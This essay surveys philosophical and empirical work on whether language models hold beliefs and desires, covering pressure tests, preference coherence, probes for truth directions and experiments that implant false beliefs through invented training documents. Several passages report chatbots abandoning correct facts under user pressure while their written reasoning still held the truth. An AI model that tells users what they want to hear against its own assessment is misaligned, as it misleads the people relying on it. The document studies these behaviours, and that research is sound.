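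To separate reasonable changes of mind from giving in, Guo and Cui (2026), in *BeliefScope*, vary evidence and pressure independently. A model might judge whether a patient should receive antibiotics with relevant new evidence, with pressure from someone who wants a particular answer, with both or with neither. Suppose, to invent some figures, that it puts the probability at 40 per cent with neither, 70 with evidence alone, 55 with pressure alone and 80 with both. The effect of evidence is the average of what it adds without pressure and with it:

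½ × [(70 − 40) + (80 − 55)] = 27.5 points.

The effect of pressure is

½ × [(55 − 40) + (80 − 70)] = 12.5 points.

A model that met Schwitzgebel's fifth condition would have a large first number and a second number close to zero. Guo and Cui found that comparisons between models could change with the answer format or control. They also found that telling a model to resist pressure could make it move in the opposite direction, which is no better a response to the evidence. Their main study used two small models, so it is better evidence about how to run such a test than about how well the leading chatbots would do.

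### Do their choices reveal desires?

Desires raise the similar question of whether a model's choices follow a pattern, because a system whose choices follow none can hardly want anything. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) argues that language models' choices form coherent preferences, and that larger models' preferences are more coherent. Researchers in this area repeatedly ask a model to choose between two outcomes. They then try to assign each outcome a number so that the model usually chooses the outcome with the higher number. Economists call these numbers utilities.

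Random choices would almost never fit such a ranking. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs, so there are 2^45, or about 35 trillion, possible sets of choices. Only 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 of them fit a ranking from best to worst, or about one in ten million.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports tests of the method on seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, using choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. Utilities inferred from some of a model's choices correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of its other choices on average, and at least 88.9 per cent for every combination of model and subject.

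This is strong evidence that the models answer such questions consistently, but much weaker evidence that they want anything. On Stalnaker's definition, someone who desires an outcome is disposed to do things that would bring it about, and choosing it on a questionnaire does not bring it about. The paper's further experiments found a gap between the models' utilities and their behaviour, since the preferences failed to work as incentives. Forcing a model to choose can also make it appear to have a preference. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes wouldn't choose between waffles and eggs until Schwitzgebel pressed it, and a person who chooses only when someone insists may not care either way.

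Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various things. If a model estimates that someone would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a mug, it should also estimate that $10 would make up for getting the mug instead of the lamp. The models' answers were not consistent in this way, and no single set of utilities could reproduce them. Because these were judgements about what somebody else wants, the failure counts against attributing precise beliefs about that person to the models, but it is not evidence about whether the models' own desires are coherent.

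Goldstein and Levinstein think what matters is whether a chatbot's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. They find the apparent planning of language models in games suggestive but not decisive.

Developers also try to give chatbots lasting goals, such as being honest and harmless. The stereotype questions give some idea of how far this training reaches. All four commercial models resisted stereotypes better than false facts. Tang and colleagues suggest that this is because developers train models not to endorse stereotypes, but don't similarly train them to defend facts against a persistent user. Yet a chatbot could avoid endorsing a stereotype, as it was trained to, and still give advice that reflects it. In one conversation, the simulated user claimed that Vietnamese people are generally thieves. The chatbot never agreed, so it did not count as collapsing, but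 it advised a traveller to act as if everyone in the country were out to get them. As with Ryle's skater, who kept to the edge, the chatbot's advice is better evidence of its dispositions than its refusal to agree.

### When a failure counts

Grzankowski and colleagues call one argument about language models' abilities the robustness strategy. If a model had a certain ability, it would succeed at every task for which that ability is enough. It fails at some of them, so we should doubt that the ability explains its successes. A tutor would similarly suspect a student of memorising answers if she did well on the tutor's own arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's.

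They accept that inferring a missing ability from a failure can be good reasoning, but only if the missing ability is the best explanation of the failure. Linguists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they manage on a particular occasion. A tired accountant who adds up a bill wrongly can still add. Language models used to be notorious for miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry". They receive text in chunks, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", and have no direct access to the letters, so the mistake comes more from how they receive the word than from an inability to count.

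People also make systematic mistakes at things they are able to do. After studying a list of words such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream", many confidently remember seeing "sleep", which was not on it. Many also answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's. Language models have made a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a boy's father dies in a car crash and a surgeon says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Models still gave that answer to a version in which the mother had died in the crash. We don't conclude from the Moses question that people can't reason, so the riddle alone should not persuade us that models can't.

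A dispositionalist can make such allowances too. Glass packed in foam is still fragile, though it doesn't break when someone drops the box. But the excuse has to identify something that interferes with the disposition, and it should predict when the failure will occur. The explanation of "strawberry" passes this test, because it predicts trouble with spelling and not with counting in general. If a defender of machine belief needed a new excuse for every failure, the machine would not have the disposition.

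It is harder to say whether pressure from a user is an excuse. Some chatbots write out their reasoning before they reply, and Tang and colleagues found that this reasoning still contained the correct position in half of Claude Sonnet 5's collapses on false facts and in 83 per cent of Gemini's and DeepSeek's. In the conversation about traffic lights, DeepSeek's reasoning included a statement that agreeing with the user would be a lie and a plan to add a correction, but the reply contained no correction. Such cases resemble a person saying "Fine, you're right" to end an argument, and they suggest that the model kept the belief* but stopped expressing it. However, the written reasoning is only more text and may leave out what influenced the reply. In the other half of Claude's cases, the reasoning did not contain the correct position either, so pressure is a weaker excuse there.

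Whether a failure counts also depends on what belief requires. A chatbot that calmly accepts a correction fails a test for belief only if belief includes the discomfort people feel at being wrong. Grzankowski and colleagues call this the specificity problem. No experiment on chatbots can solve it, because it concerns which human traits the test should include.

### Whose beliefs are they?

We can't apply the conditions for belief* until we have decided whose dispositions we are testing. If a chatbot tells one user that a meeting is on Tuesday and another that it is on Friday, it seems to contradict itself. But if each conversation involves a separate believer, the two believers may simply disagree.

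Chalmers argues that we talk to a virtual entity bound to the memory of a single conversation. He calls it a thread, a series of processing steps in which each step receives the conversation so far from the one before. Congdon recounts how Chalmers rules out the alternatives. The model is only a long list of numbers, which does nothing until a computer uses it. The computer is a poor candidate because companies spread conversations over many machines and can move one between machines without the user noticing. A particular model running on whichever machines are available is ruled out too, because a company can switch models during a conversation and the user still seems to be talking to the same thing.

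Congdon mostly agrees, but doubts that a thread is as unified as it seems. Two different models could in principle take turns producing single tokens, and he expects the result would still make sense. He therefore thinks that threads, if they exist at all, exist only at the level of individual tokens. But a single token is too small a unit for studying belief, because it can't be consistent or inconsistent with anything, and the dispositions we want to explain extend over whole conversations.

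In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) attribute the beliefs to the character that a user talks to. They compare it with characters in the role-playing game Dungeons and Dragons. Callum, who plays a bard, can predict what Roberta's character, the Ruthless Queen, will do by considering what the Queen wants. But he can predict it at least as well by considering what Roberta believes about the Queen and Roberta's wish to keep the game going. The second method also works when Roberta stops playing to order a pizza, so there is no need to suppose that the Queen has a mind of her own.

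Keeling and Street argue that with a chatbot there is no Roberta. Several models may contribute to one conversation, and outside conversations between a user and an assistant, even a trained model produces text that is hard to interpret as coming from anyone with beliefs and desires. The character might still exist only in the user's imagination. In the film *Cast Away*, a stranded man called Chuck makes a companion of a volleyball he names Wilson. Keeling and Street imagine Chuck's brother joining him on the island and each man trying to predict what Wilson will do next. The brothers would have no reason to agree, because Wilson does nothing that could correct them. Two people making predictions about a chatbot's character could check them against its replies, so their views would tend to become similar.

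The comparison with Wilson is persuasive, but it only rules out the view that users invent everything. It leaves open whether the character or the thread has the beliefs, and one thread may contain more than one character. Keeling and Street allow that a character can change gradually during a conversation, as a child does while growing up. They also suggest that a prompt designed to override a model's training may replace one character with another. So if a chatbot gives in after twenty challenges, its character may have changed its mind, or a more agreeable character may have taken over. On Chalmers's view, there is one thread throughout, and its quasi-beliefs have changed.

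Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's answers depend on the particular conversation. They had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. The piece of reasoning a model started with accounted for about half the variation in its answers about a case. Yet answers that followed one piece of reasoning helped to predict answers that followed another, so beliefs tend to be shared across conversations with the same model.

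We may not need to assign every belief to the same bearer. The information that Paris is the capital of France is available in practically every conversation with a model, so it does little harm to say that the model believes it. The date of a user's meeting exists only in one conversation, or in the calendar that the assistant consults. If the assistant is playing a pirate who thinks there is treasure under the car park, only the pirate thinks so. We already speak similarly about people and institutions when we say that a company knows about a fault that most of its employees have never heard of.

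### Mental words in research papers

Some researchers think their colleagues use words like "believes" and "wants" too readily. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compare research on whether AI systems scheme, or secretly pursue their own goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argue that the earlier researchers attributed too many human traits to the apes, relied too heavily on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. They warn that researchers studying scheming could make the same mistakes.

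The studies of pressure show how easily this can happen. Tang and colleagues write that their results suggest a model "chooses to please a user". They observed that the correct claim was in the model's reasoning but not in its reply. To show that the model was trying to please, they would need to vary what pleases the user, for instance by having some users say they enjoy being corrected, and see whether the replies changed to match. They found that emotional appeals weakened a model's position 44 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for appeals to logic. But this would also happen if models had learned from human writing that people often give way to someone who is upset.

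Sokol and colleagues are more careful. They say that a model "endorses" a claim when its output presents the claim as true, and they specify that this doesn't imply the intentions a person would have. Congdon suggests saying that a system "predicts" and "steers" instead of saying that it believes and desires.

Smolin and Wilder answer that tests for deception already rely on mental words, so researchers should check whether using those words helps them predict anything. Grzankowski and colleagues, in their general defence of mental language, add that a word can be defined technically in a way that leaves the dispute open. For example, they are willing to define a model's "cognitive bias" as an unexpected but systematic departure from the best performance on a task.

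The complaint is fair when researchers use a mental word instead of a test, as happened in some of the ape research. But changing the vocabulary would not help much. A researcher who says a model steers towards agreement needs the same evidence as one who says it wants to agree, including evidence of what the model does when the reply that agrees with the user is not the one that would please them.

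## Measurements inside language models

When a chatbot gives in to a persistent user, its replies may not show whether its belief has changed or only its answer. Someone who thinks belief is an inner state will want to look for that state. Nobody knows how to do this with a person, but researchers can record every number in a language model while it runs and change any of them.

A model turns each token of its input into a long list of numbers and revises that list in one layer after another. Researchers call these temporary numbers activations. Training fixes the model's weights, which then stay the same throughout a conversation. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, has 4,096 activations per token at each of its 32 layers, or about 131,000 per token. Chalmers suggests that activations correspond to what a system is judging at the moment, and weights to the beliefs it isn't using at the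 moment, like those of the sleeping secretary.

### Probes and interventions

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a network's activations. To build one for truth, researchers give the model many statements labelled true or false and record the activations. The probe is given only the activations and labels, not the statements themselves, and learns a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum is high for true statements and low for false ones.

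Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that a scheduling assistant has only two activations and that the probe has learned to give them weights of 2 and 1. When the assistant processes "The meeting is on Tuesday", the activations are 1.2 and −0.4, so the sum is

2 × 1.2 + 1 × (−0.4) = 2.0.

When the model processes "The meeting is on Friday", the activations are −0.9 and 0.3, and the sum is −1.5. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^−z), where z is the sum, turns the two sums into probabilities of 88 and 18 per cent. If we picture activations as points in space, the weights give the direction from false statements to true ones, which researchers call a truth direction.

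Goldstein and Levinstein describe a well-known example of probing. Researchers trained a small language model to continue games of Othello, giving it only lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3" and never the rules or a picture of the board. Probes could still detect from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of only 1.7 per cent.

Yet the model might not have been tracking the board. A probe that could recover the list of moves from the activations, and that learned the rules of Othello during its own training, could have computed the position itself. Its success would then show that the position can be inferred from the activations, but not that the model uses that information.

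An intervention tests whether the model uses the information. Researchers change the activations that the probe relies on and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. If they edit a black square to white, a model that uses this record of the board should predict moves that are legal on the altered board. The Othello model did. In the meeting example, changing the first activation from 1.2 to −1.2 would lower the probe's estimate for Tuesday from 88 to 6 per cent. That drop follows from the probe's arithmetic alone, so we learn something about the assistant only if it then stops planning for Tuesday.

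### The search for a truth direction

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained early probes for truth, which classified the statements in their datasets with impressive accuracy. The datasets contained sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" but none with the word "not". Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences the same year. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) reports that accuracy on common facts then fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60, about what guessing would achieve, even after the probes had trained on other negated sentences. The probes had detected something other than truth that accompanied it in the original sentences.

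Probes' errors on negated sentences now seem to depend on which layer is measured. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on every layer of four models. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on affirmative sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect from the fourth layer onwards. Yet between the fourth and tenth layers, they rated almost all true negated sentences as false and almost all false ones as true. In the middle layers, they handled both kinds well. The early layers apparently encode whether a sentence contains "not" before the model has computed whether the sentence is true.

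Poulis and colleagues found other limits when they tested statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. They scored each probe by how often it rated a true statement above a false one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On lists of five cities, a probe trained on lists of two scored only 0.57, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. So the activations did carry information about whether the longer statements were true, but along a different direction. Sums with several steps caused similar trouble. Even adding the question "Is the following correct?" made the truth direction for simple facts almost perpendicular to the original one.

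*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the successes with the failures by proposing that models have some truth directions that work across many subjects and others that work only for one, such as logic or ethics. Probes trained on a single subject often fail on another, but a probe trained on all of them together does well. Intervening along the narrow directions also changes behaviour more effectively than intervening along a general one.

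Researchers can often tell from a model's activations whether it represents a simple statement as true, but they have no method that works in every case. The models that Poulis and colleagues tested have at most about 9 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of 2026, and larger models may represent truth more consistently. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found consistent truth directions only in the more capable models it examined, and left open whether those models use these directions.

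### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling an inner representation a belief, and a representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree. Suppose engineers find a pattern of activations in the scheduling assistant that seems to mark statements as true, including "The meeting is on Tuesday".

- **Accuracy.** The pattern should be right about matters on which the assistant ought to be right. If the calendar entry is for Tuesday, the pattern should mark that statement as true, and it should do as well with the other entries.
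- **Coherence.** It should treat "Tuesday is the day of the meeting" in the same way and "The meeting is not on Tuesday" in the opposite way. If a probe gives the original statement a probability of 0.9 and its negation 0.4, these add up to 1.3 instead of 1. The pattern should also cover combinations, such as "The meeting is on Tuesday and Priya is away".
- **Uniformity.** The same pattern should mark truths about other subjects, such as train times and capital cities.
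- **Use.** The assistant should rely on the pattern. If engineers edit it to mark Tuesday as false, the assistant should stop sending its reminder on Monday evening.

Accuracy and coherence together are not enough, because a probe could pass both tests while tracking what most people believe. Researchers can test a probe only on settled facts, and nearly every settled fact is also widely believed and easy to check online.

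Use is the hardest standard to test. If researchers edit a model's representation of the word "People" from plural to singular, they know the model should continue with "is" instead of "are". The effects of a belief are less predictable, because true beliefs are as useful for deceiving a user as for helping one, but lead to different outputs. Herrmann and Levinstein deal with this version of the umbrella objection by specifying the goal. They imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain to stay dry. If researchers edit the model's representation of "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation.

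Some models have passed tests of this kind. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that amplifying the representation of a belief the model had not acted on shifted its decision towards that belief more often than chance would explain. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) compares two models that make recommendations. When researchers injected a new belief into the middle layers, the first model's recommendation matched that belief with an accuracy of 0.77, where chance is 0.5. The second model scored only 0.52, so it seems to encode beliefs that it hardly uses. Even in the first model, editing the belief in the upper layers did not steer the recommendation, although those layers still encoded it.

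Uniformity matters mainly because it makes beliefs easier for researchers to find. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model that tracks the truth in a more piecemeal way would have beliefs in some sense, and that many theories of belief require no inner representation. They chose to look inside language models because they thought, in 2024, that the models' behaviour provided too little evidence, as the models neither planned far ahead nor acted on the world. This reason is weaker now that assistants plan trips, run programs and manage calendars.

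### Implanting false beliefs

Researchers can also study beliefs by trying to create them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make language models believe 24 false claims, then tested how far the models' behaviour and activations reflected those claims. Some claims concerned recent events, some were subtle technical errors, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane, and some plainly contradicted basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

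They compared three methods, mostly on a model with 70 billion parameters. The first was to state the false claim in the model's instructions, using the most convincing of 20 versions. The second was to edit the weights associated with the claim directly. The third was to train the model further on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, written as if the claim were true and mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

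The tests of how widely a belief spread used tasks that depended on it only indirectly. A model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. Both the instructions and the documents affected such tasks, but direct editing did not do so reliably.

The researchers then challenged the beliefs by telling the models that their training had included something false and asking what they "actually believe". They also had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Beliefs from instructions often failed these tests, while those from documents mostly survived, except for some of the most implausible. Having a model reason for longer before answering made little difference. Four turns is short, though, compared with the 25 that Tang and colleagues used to talk many chatbots out of ordinary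 facts.

Inside the models, a standard truth probe classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. It did so whether the claims were implanted through instructions or documents, although the models often dropped the beliefs from instructions under pressure. So the probe could not distinguish lasting beliefs from those the models would soon drop.

In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any direction that separated implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model and added 20 subjects they had left alone. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each subject. The probe recognised most of the falsehoods, but it missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

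The model may still believe a falsehood that the probe classifies as false. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected traces of this difference. Similarly, a person's false memory might look different from a real one on a brain scan, even though the person is equally convinced of both.

The model that learned the false law of gravity is a good example of in-between believing. It used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but often identified the law as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum might say that it had stored two contradictory beliefs. Schwitzgebel would say that it only partly fitted the usual pattern for the belief. A probe that sorts claims into true and false can't show which description is right.

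### Looking for goals

Researchers have studied desires much less. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a model moving through a maze of squares towards a goal. In some mazes it had to collect a key to open a door, and it succeeded every time. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves took it towards the key.

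Probes could read a rough map from the model's activations, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal. They could also read some of its upcoming moves, and the moves fitted the map fairly well. But the goal's position on the map does not show that the model wants to reach it, any more than a tourist map shows that its owner wants to visit the museum. The best evidence about what attracted the model was that it kept drifting towards a useless key.

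Intentions raise the same difficulty. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, discuss a proposal that starts from function vectors, which are patterns that form when a model sees a few examples of a task, such as pairs of words and their opposites, and that make it continue the task. Like intentions, they represent something to be done in fairly abstract terms. But an intention also involves commitment. Someone who intends to go to a meeting turns down other appointments at that hour and doesn't reconsider every few minutes. We would have to see how the model behaves over time to know whether its function vectors have a similar effect.

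### From representations to attitudes

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models meet the requirements of the main philosophical theories of representation. Some theories require an inner state to carry information about the world, as smoke carries information about fire, and probes provide evidence that models' inner states do. Fodor also required the state to cause behaviour, which interventions can test, and to take part in recognisable reasoning. Other theories require the relations among inner states to mirror relations among the things represented, as they do in models' representations of colours and directions. Still others require a history of selection, like the one that gave hearts the function of pumping blood, and Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training serves as that selection for a model.

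They conclude that language models represent the world. The evidence supports this well, at least for the models and subjects researchers have examined. But belief requires more than representation, because we can also represent things we only imagine, fear or suppose.

Chalmers wants researchers to try to cover that further step by keeping a running log of a system's attitudes. He calls this programme propositional interpretability, because it concerns attitudes to whole propositions, such as that the meeting is on Tuesday. Many current methods identify only concepts. They may show that "kill" and "humans" are both active in a model without showing whether it is representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even if researchers recovered the whole proposition, they would still have to work out which attitude the model had to it. Chalmers notes that there is little existing work on attitudes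 other than belief and knowledge. A log of activations alone would also omit inactive beliefs, which on his account are in the weights.

Chalmers compares this task with a problem Lewis set in 1974. Lewis imagined that we knew every physical fact about a man called Karl and had to work out what he believed, wanted and meant. Davidson had posed a similar problem but allowed the interpreter to use only behaviour. When a language model's weights are available, we are almost in the position of Lewis's interpreter, but we still can't list the model's beliefs because we have no rule for determining which physical facts make something a belief.

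### Why internals need behaviour

Friedman and Duede argue that any such rule will have to mention behaviour. They illustrate this with the difference between belief and acceptance. A barrister may accept that her client is innocent, and reason and speak accordingly throughout the trial, without believing it. Acceptance like hers guides action, fits with her other assumptions and can concern almost any subject, so it could meet most of the standards for a belief. We tell the two apart by seeing what happens when circumstances change. A belief responds to evidence and stays much the same from one setting to another, whereas acceptance depends on practical needs. If the barrister's own savings were at stake, she might stop relying on her client's innocence.

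Current probes are far too coarse to distinguish acceptance from belief. The results of Slocum and colleagues support this, since only outside pressure revealed which implanted claims a model would give up. Better probes might some day detect acceptance directly. But to train one, researchers would first have to sort examples of acceptance from examples of belief by what the system did in different circumstances.

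This practical difficulty reflects what belief is. An inner state with a given content counts as a belief only because of the part it plays in the system. Similarly, a slip of paper with "Meeting on Tuesday" written on it could be a reminder, a line from a play or a lie meant for a rival. Which of these it is depends on what someone does with it, and analysing the ink won't reveal that.

Realists can reply that behaviour is also a poor guide on its own. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, imagine developers who train a system to answer questions about the weather, rewarding correct answers but able to check only what their instruments measure. One system might learn to report what it believes, and another to give whatever answer the developers would judge correct. If the developers make no mistakes during training, the two systems give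 the same answers then, but they may give different answers later, when the developers would be wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method that relies only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest system.

This is a strong reason to look inside machines, but a weaker one to think that belief is a hidden state. The proof assumes that the system has beliefs, in the form of a causal model of its environment, and concerns whether training can make it report them. The two systems would also say different things in situations that never came up in training. A dispositionalist counts that difference as part of what the systems believe, and can welcome a probe that reveals it before those situations arise.

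Ryle was right that finding an item inside a person or a machine would not tell us what they believe unless we already knew what such an item does. He was less right to suggest that finding it would only let us make predictions we already make. An engineer who knows which activations the assistant relies on can predict what it will do in untested conditions and edit those activations to change what it does, which someone who knows only its past behaviour cannot do.

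Functionalists can accept the whole argument. Lewis defined belief by its causal role, so he would have expected that nobody could recognise a belief without knowing its causes and effects. Functionalists still claim that something real must fill that role, and interventions can test this. For instance, a useful experiment would check whether editing a representation also changes the degree of belief that Smolin and Wilder infer from a model's answers.

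### When behaviour and internals come apart

The positions on belief differ most clearly when a system's behaviour and inner states don't match. The system might behave as if it held a belief although nothing inside it corresponds to that belief, or it might contain the right representation and never act on it.

| Position | Right behaviour, no matching state | Matching state, no effect on behaviour |
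|---|---|---|
| Dispositionalism | It has the belief, if the behaviour is varied and stable enough | It lacks the belief |
| Interpretivism | It has the belief, if the best interpretation includes it | It lacks the belief |
| Lewis's functionalism | It lacks the belief, unless several parts fill the role together | It lacks the belief |
| Representationalism | It lacks the belief | It lacks the belief, unless something is blocking a representation that it would otherwise use |
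| Eliminativism | There are no beliefs to have | There are no beliefs to have |
| Fictionalism | Attributing the belief is useful, though not literally true | Attributing the belief serves little purpose |

They disagree most about cases where a system behaves well without a matching internal state. Real examples are hard to establish because when a probe finds nothing, the state may be spread across the network or have a shape the probe can't detect. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that models represent some estimates along curved surfaces rather than a single straight direction. The imaginary assistant that is only a patchwork of routines therefore remains a better example than any model researchers have examined.

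There is better evidence that some information inside a model fails to guide its behaviour. Almost everyone would refuse to call such information a belief if it never had any effect. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b in a maze with a key and a locked door. They used probes to estimate the model's belief about its location, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each square. They then calculated how much value it lost by not making the best move given that belief.

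Suppose a probe gives an 80 per cent chance that the model takes itself to be beside the door and 20 per cent that it takes itself to be beside the key. Moving up is worth 3 in the first place and 0 in the second, while moving left is worth 1 and 2. The average value of moving up is

0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4,

and the average value of moving left is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2.

If the model moves left, the gap between belief and action is 1.2. In the experiment, the average gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268 when the model reasoned before moving. Its moves had become more consistent with its apparent beliefs, although its activations gave a less precise picture of where it was. These figures are rough because the inferred values correctly predicted only 45 per cent of new moves after reasoning, while guessing among the four directions would be right 25 per cent of the time.

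Okcu and colleagues also tried to change the model's moves by editing its activations. They chose a place where a probe could measure how settled the model was on a move, and pushed the activations in a direction associated with a different move. The model made that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, no more often than when they pushed in a random direction. Inserting a sentence that recommended another move into the model's written reasoning worked far better. But the activation edits targeted the choice of move, not the model's picture of the maze, so they don't show that the picture had no effect. Replacing all the activations in that stretch of reasoning redirected about a fifth of the moves, so the small edits may have been the wrong ones.

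In three cases the model correctly reported, when the researchers asked it separately, that a wall blocked its way, and then walked into the wall. A dispositionalist would say that it only half believed the wall was there, because it said so but didn't act on it. A representationalist might compare it to the driver who heads for the closed bridge and remembers the email too late. Both would want to know what the model usually does when it reports a wall. Where the researchers checked, the move it favoured was among the best available 77 per cent of the time. The collisions therefore look more like the driver's lapse than like Andi's stored sentence about giraffes, which never affected anything she said or did.
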